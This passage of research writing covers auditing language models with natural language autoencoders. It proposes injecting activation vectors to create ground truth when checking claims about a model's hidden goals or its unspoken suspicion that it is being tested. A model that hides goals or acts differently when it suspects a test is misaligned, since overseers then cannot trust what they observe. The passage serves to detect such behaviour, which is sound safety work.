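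Claims about hidden goals and unspoken suspicion of a test are the hardest to check, because there is no record of the truth for a production model. Šekrst and Geld point out that these are also the cases in which auditors most want to use NLAs. One way to get such a record is to create the internal state deliberately. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proposes adding different vectors to a model's activations while it processes the same transcript. A program that reads only the transcript could then only guess which vector was added, so a verbalizer that described the difference correctly must have obtained it from the activation. The researcher would still have to show by another method that the vector produced the intended state, and check that the altered activations are similar enough to those the verbalizer was trained on.
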